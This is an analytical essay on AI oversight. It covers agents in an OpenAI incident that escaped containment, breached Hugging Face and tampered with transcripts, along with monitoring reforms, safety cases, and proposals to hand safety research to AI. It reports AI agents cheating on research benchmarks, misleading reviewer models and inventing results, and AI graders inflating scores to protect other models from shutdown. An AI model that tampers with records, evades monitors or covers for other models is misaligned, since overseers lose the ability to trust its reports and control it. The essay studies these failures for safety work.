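The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded commands or results differed from what had happened. METR's first search for deception missed the tampering. A later search specifically for tampering found the 96 transcripts but missed several known cases. All the alterations METR found were small experiments, and the preparations for them were visible earlier in the transcripts. An altered record that looked complete could therefore fool a monitor that read only the later part of a run.

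OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR, however, found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

METR also found a good way to measure how much an investigation has missed. It drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It traced 99 to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action that sent the message. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Without this check, METR might have mistaken that set for the whole incident.

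### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitoring covers the models' reasoning, actions and sequences of actions. In a separate statement, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is using significantly more computing power for this monitoring.

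OpenAI has also changed what happens after a flag. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Responders may end the run, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt is now enough reason to pause a run, whereas the June run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

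OpenAI says the new monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Both claims are plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI had already studied the incident and improved its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would catch something new. The company gives no false-alarm rate for either system. The result may also not carry over to Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

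Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misconduct in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. If a monitor read 100,000 runs a day and wrongly alerted staff to 0.1% of them, it would raise 100 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, these would take 50 hours of staff time, and people under that pressure might start dismissing alerts too quickly. Küsters concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection. The incident doesn't establish that, because the monitoring apparently wasn't in use on these runs, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to answer him.

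A monitor's reports should also track how serious alerts are, because the total number can hide a growing problem. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

### What a safety case would need

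A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company could require one before it begins or resumes training a powerful model. The safety case would have to cover how the model is likely to behave after alignment training, whether its environment can contain it, and whether someone would notice and stop it if both alignment and containment failed. Korbak and colleagues have outlined a case that control measures make it safe to deploy a possibly misaligned model, but Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the outline, say that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

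The table sets out what the monitoring part might need, and what OpenAI's August report provides.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the runs that matter | The share of runs with tools that it covers | A goal of covering them all |
| It detects serious misconduct | Detection rates for several kinds of misconduct, including some its developers haven't used to improve it | Retrospective claims about the July attack, without rates |
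| People can handle its alerts | False alarms per day at real volumes | No figures |
| Someone stops a dangerous run in time | Measured times from flag to shutdown, including at night | 30-minute targets |
| Its evidence is genuine | Tests in which an agent tries to alter the transcript | A statement that observed tampering didn't affect the logs |

The parts of the case also depend on one another. In July, agents developed their more powerful ways of altering transcripts after breaking out of part of their test environment, so a failure of containment weakened the evidence available to a monitor. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would make the system look safer than it was. For example, if containment fails in 1% of runs and monitoring misses 10% of incidents, multiplying gives one undetected escape per 1,000 runs. But if an escaped agent can mislead the monitor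 half the time, the actual rate is at least five per 1,000.

Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues that could supply some of this evidence. The first is oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether the oversight it already uses would catch the attempt. This could test the whole chain, including whether the person on call stops the run. The second is to look back at known defects and record what human or automated review each had received and how long it took to find. This can show where supervision is slow, but it leaves out defects that nobody has found.

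### Scalable oversight in production

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and OpenAI's record is consistent with that finding. Its August plan describes monitors, alerts and shutdown procedures, but not debate, nested oversight or any similar protocol. Bodkin and colleagues use the term "AI control" for measures that limit what an untrusted model can do, and they acknowledge that developers already apply such measures to running agents.

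Whether OpenAI's monitoring counts as scalable oversight depends partly on the definition. It might qualify if the term covers any weaker AI system supervising a stronger one, but OpenAI doesn't say which models do the monitoring. A laboratory could also be using scalable oversight protocols without saying so publicly.

Less formal AI supervision is also happening. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon as saying that staff have "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of Astra to read or use the first copy's output. People were still reading the code about one model generation earlier, according to roon. The second copy is likely to share the first one's misconceptions.

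### How far the record generalises

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's alerts and response comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both rely on the company's report for the missed warnings, so neither is independent confirmation. METR saw unredacted transcripts and took no payment for its assessment. But OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, and METR says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions.

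Agents at other companies have probably behaved similarly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies. But how quickly each company notices and responds depends on its own staff, tools and rules. OpenAI's eight-day delay can't be treated as typical of the industry, or even of OpenAI, because this incident became public after its victim discovered it. Monitors may stop other incidents before they attract attention, and incidents that nobody notices leave no record.

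## Proposals to hand safety work over to AI systems

In all the arrangements described so far, people can still open a transcript or stop a run, even if they don't do so in time. Some researchers think companies will eventually have to do without this oversight. AI systems would do safety research on their successors, judge whether those successors were safe and decide what to do next, with little human checking.

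### What deference means

A company that uses AI as a tool might have an agent write the code for a safety test, then have its staff run the test and interpret the results. It would be deferring to AI if it asked an AI whether its next model is safe to train and acted on the answer, even though nobody at the company could check it.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines deference as having AI systems do nearly all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, managing other serious risks and making strategic decisions. In full deference, people trust the AI with everything, and would be in trouble if it were seeking power for itself. A company can also defer on only some tasks, for example by letting AI systems choose the experiments while people decide when to train a stronger model.

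In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that alignment research is safe or good. AI systems could match the best human researchers well before then, while people still evaluate their work.

Redwood Research hopes that the first AI systems in charge, though imperfect, will be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, and that each generation will do the same for the next. The total risk depends heavily on whether this happens. If the first system has a 5% chance of approving a dangerous successor and every later generation is equally fallible, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 40%. If each generation halves the risk, the chance falls to about 10%. Risk also accumulates in nested oversight, because every step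 has to succeed.

### A specification for the job

The essay comes closest to a job analysis for this role, though its author admits that it doesn't clearly establish exactly what deference requires. It describes a capability profile and an alignment profile, and proposes behavioural tests, many of which apply to both. The table lists the main requirements alongside the tests that seem most relevant to each.

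| Profile | What the AI needs | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Skill at messy conceptual research | Have it work in a field that experts can judge, such as string theory, or try to reproduce unpublished findings |
| Capability | Good judgement where feedback is slow or absent | Ask for forecasts that testers can later check, without having trained it to forecast |
| Capability | Ability to anticipate safety problems | Give it trial projects in safety research, starting with small ones |
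| Alignment | Acceptance of correction and shutdown, and no attempts to seize power | Put it in situations where misbehaving would be easy and rewarding |
| Alignment | Real effort on work that nobody can check | Train it under weaker oversight, then use better oversight to see what it does |
| Alignment | Stable values and sound reasoning over long projects | Run a project a fifth as long as the planned deployment |

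Redwood Research suggests that the AI should be capable enough to match top human experts in safety research and in managing the wider situation. It should also be aligned enough that the outcome is as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work. The AI would have to maintain this alignment standard across thousands of copies or more, each working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed.

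Checking the work is a bigger obstacle than its length. If an AI completes the equivalent of several years of conceptual research, people may need months or years to decide whether it is any good. Length is less of a problem because testers can run a trial a fifth as long and extrapolate only fivefold from the results.

The proposed answer is to study how a model's behaviour changes with the quality of oversight. For example, developers could train three versions of a model, with careless, ordinary and excellent checking, and then examine all three closely on harder tasks. If the carelessly checked version misreports its results far more often than the others, the developers should expect trouble on tasks that even their best checkers can't judge. If all three behave equally well, the developers have some reason to expect good behaviour on those tasks too.

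All of this assumes that someone has already ruled out scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal. The essay also assumes that models don't behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests developers can't yet take that for granted.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, you could check the equations (output-focused) or look at who wrote it and how (process-focused). Most real judgements mix the two.

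Output-focused evaluation works best when there is a number to improve, such as the rate at which a model gives in to flattery. It also works fairly well in experimental science, where a wrong interpretation usually leads to a wrong prediction eventually. It is weakest for conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers a safety argument has to cover. People can reason and argue about such questions but may never observe the answer, and experts continue to disagree. Dividing the question into smaller ones might not help enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of people with no physics training could judge a new piece of string theory, even if they split it into small parts and had AI systems debate the issues for them.

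*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people miss, much as training on a judge's verdicts can leave the errors that the judge misses. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

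When people can't judge a piece of work, they have to rely more on what they know about whoever did it. A manager who can't follow a colleague's proof may still have good reason to think the colleague is competent and honest. For an AI, the equivalent evidence would come from its training, its internal activity and its behaviour on tasks people can check. But people can infer little from good behaviour on those tasks about how the AI will behave on other tasks unless they know how it generalises, and a scheming model would have a strong reason to behave well where people can check.

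Carlsmith proposes automating experimental safety research first, because people can evaluate it reasonably well. The automated researchers could then run large numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual safety research. This order is sensible, but it works only if the lessons from research that people can check also apply to conceptual research.

### Research with a score and research without one

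*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, tested whether AI agents could train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the research literature, propose and test training methods, and share the results. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

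Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any of them fails to improve. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

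For comparison, 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents could test and revise theirs, and their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per fault. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average. The results show that agents can search many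 methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than people.

In another experiment, which comes closer to deference, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit with Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the result is weak evidence about the model's overall alignment.

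Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. To write their own papers, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate computing power for experiments. One of the researchers behind each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

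The agents surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with reasonable ideas but abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small or artificial tests. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews suggest that the AI reviewers could recognise poor research, but neither paper deserved acceptance, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught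 all five.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which the paper discloses as a possible source of bias. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Both main experiments used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the model. Chen and colleagues had already decided what counted as success, while the agents in the other study had to work out what evidence would answer the question. An AI that oversees its successors would need to do both kinds of task. For example, it might lower a measured rate of deception and then have to decide whether the metric still measured deception accurately.

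### Whether the supervisor is trustworthy

A supervisor that is good at finding faults can also hide them, so skill alone doesn't establish trust. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) with Opus 4.8 as the researcher. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Opus 4.8 also approved the code beforehand and decided which suspected cases were real, so it may have missed forms of cheating that it doesn't recognise.

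A supervisor might also misreport what another model has done. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened, study finds*, models had tasks, such as evaluating another AI agent, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if completed. Some graders altered the scores, in some cases only when they thought no human was watching. Nobody had told them to protect the other model. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* classifies such behaviour and lists score inflation alongside tampering with shutdown mechanisms.

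The researchers built these situations to put honest reporting in conflict with another model's survival. The results show that a supervisor that is accurate in routine cases may not be accurate when its report has consequences for the model it supervises. The judges that mislabelled refusals when told how developers would use the labels had a similar problem. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, their results don't show how often a supervisor would cover up misconduct in ordinary work, and a motive can't be inferred from the altered scores.

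Testers could check whether a supervisor fails to report misconduct it is able to detect by giving it the same misconduct under different conditions. They could vary what happens to the supervisee after a report, whether it is a copy of the supervisor, and whether anyone seems to be watching. If the supervisor reported 95 of 100 cases when nothing depended on the verdict and 70 when a report would lead to a shutdown, lack of skill couldn't explain the difference. Equal rates would be encouraging, though a supervisor that recognised all the conditions as tests could also produce them. Its internal activity might help show whether it recognised them.

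### Who supervises the supervisor

If a second AI checks the first, someone has to check the second, and so on. A person can end this regress by spot-checking verdicts, which works if they select cases at random and can tell a right verdict from a wrong one. In conceptual research, though, spot checks mostly measure how often the AI makes mistakes that people notice.

Independent models could catch more, but even models from different developers can share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues extend this concern to bodies of evidence. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

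As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming before you read the papers. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is safe, and has a one in three chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten papers reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the chance of scheming falls only to about 5%. Further papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

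Another way to stop the regress is to use tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that an expert can judge but a layperson can't, so that laypeople can test a method of oversight and the expert can score it. They also suggest research completed after a model's training data ends. Unpublished papers serve the same purpose, so the method Kirgis and colleagues used is a partial trial of Redwood Research's proposal. None of these tests can cover questions that no human can answer, so for those questions the regress ends in an assumption about how models generalise.

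The three approaches can still support each other. Testers could use tasks with known answers to measure how often human checkers and a second model miss the same errors. If they usually miss different errors, using both leaves far fewer errors undetected than using either alone.

### Handing over early or waiting

The best argument for early handover is that people can't check work as fast as AI systems could produce it. A thousand AI systems working at 50 times human speed would do 50,000 days of human work every day. Even if people could check work ten times faster than they could produce it, 100 reviewers would cover only 2% of the total. Carlsmith warns that if AI systems were also speeding up the development of more capable models, safety research that depended on slow and scarce humans would probably fall behind.

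Redwood Research uses "early" to mean at a low level of capability. It argues for deferring to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. A company that postponed handover but kept training stronger models could end up depending on more dangerous ones. Redwood also says that deferring in a hurry poses huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better.

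The argument for delaying handover is that current tests don't yet show that AI systems can be trusted with safety work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AI systems with no intention to deceive could produce a convincing safety assessment that was badly wrong. In other sciences, later experiments can often correct such errors, but in AI safety people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model. Handover could also be hard to reverse, because people who stop following the research gradually lose the ability to judge it.

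Slowing the development of more capable models would address both concerns. If that isn't possible, the decision to hand over safety work depends largely on whether human checkers still catch important errors that AI supervisors miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help answer this question. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. The experiment would be especially informative if people and AI supervisors also searched separately. If the AI supervisors found nearly all the errors and people added almost nothing, human checking would provide little protection, and the case for handover would be stronger. If people kept finding serious errors that the AI supervisors missed, the case for delay would be stronger.

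Advocates of delay should worry less if original authors began to accept agents' work on conceptual safety questions, and if supervisors reported misconduct equally often whatever the consequences. If weaker oversight in training led to more misreporting on hard tasks, advocates of early handover should worry more, because the tasks they want to hand over are the hardest to oversee.

The experiment with hidden errors could also show that people and AI supervisors both miss most of the errors. Neither could then be relied on to declare a new model safe, which would be a reason to stop training more capable models until someone found a better way to check them.
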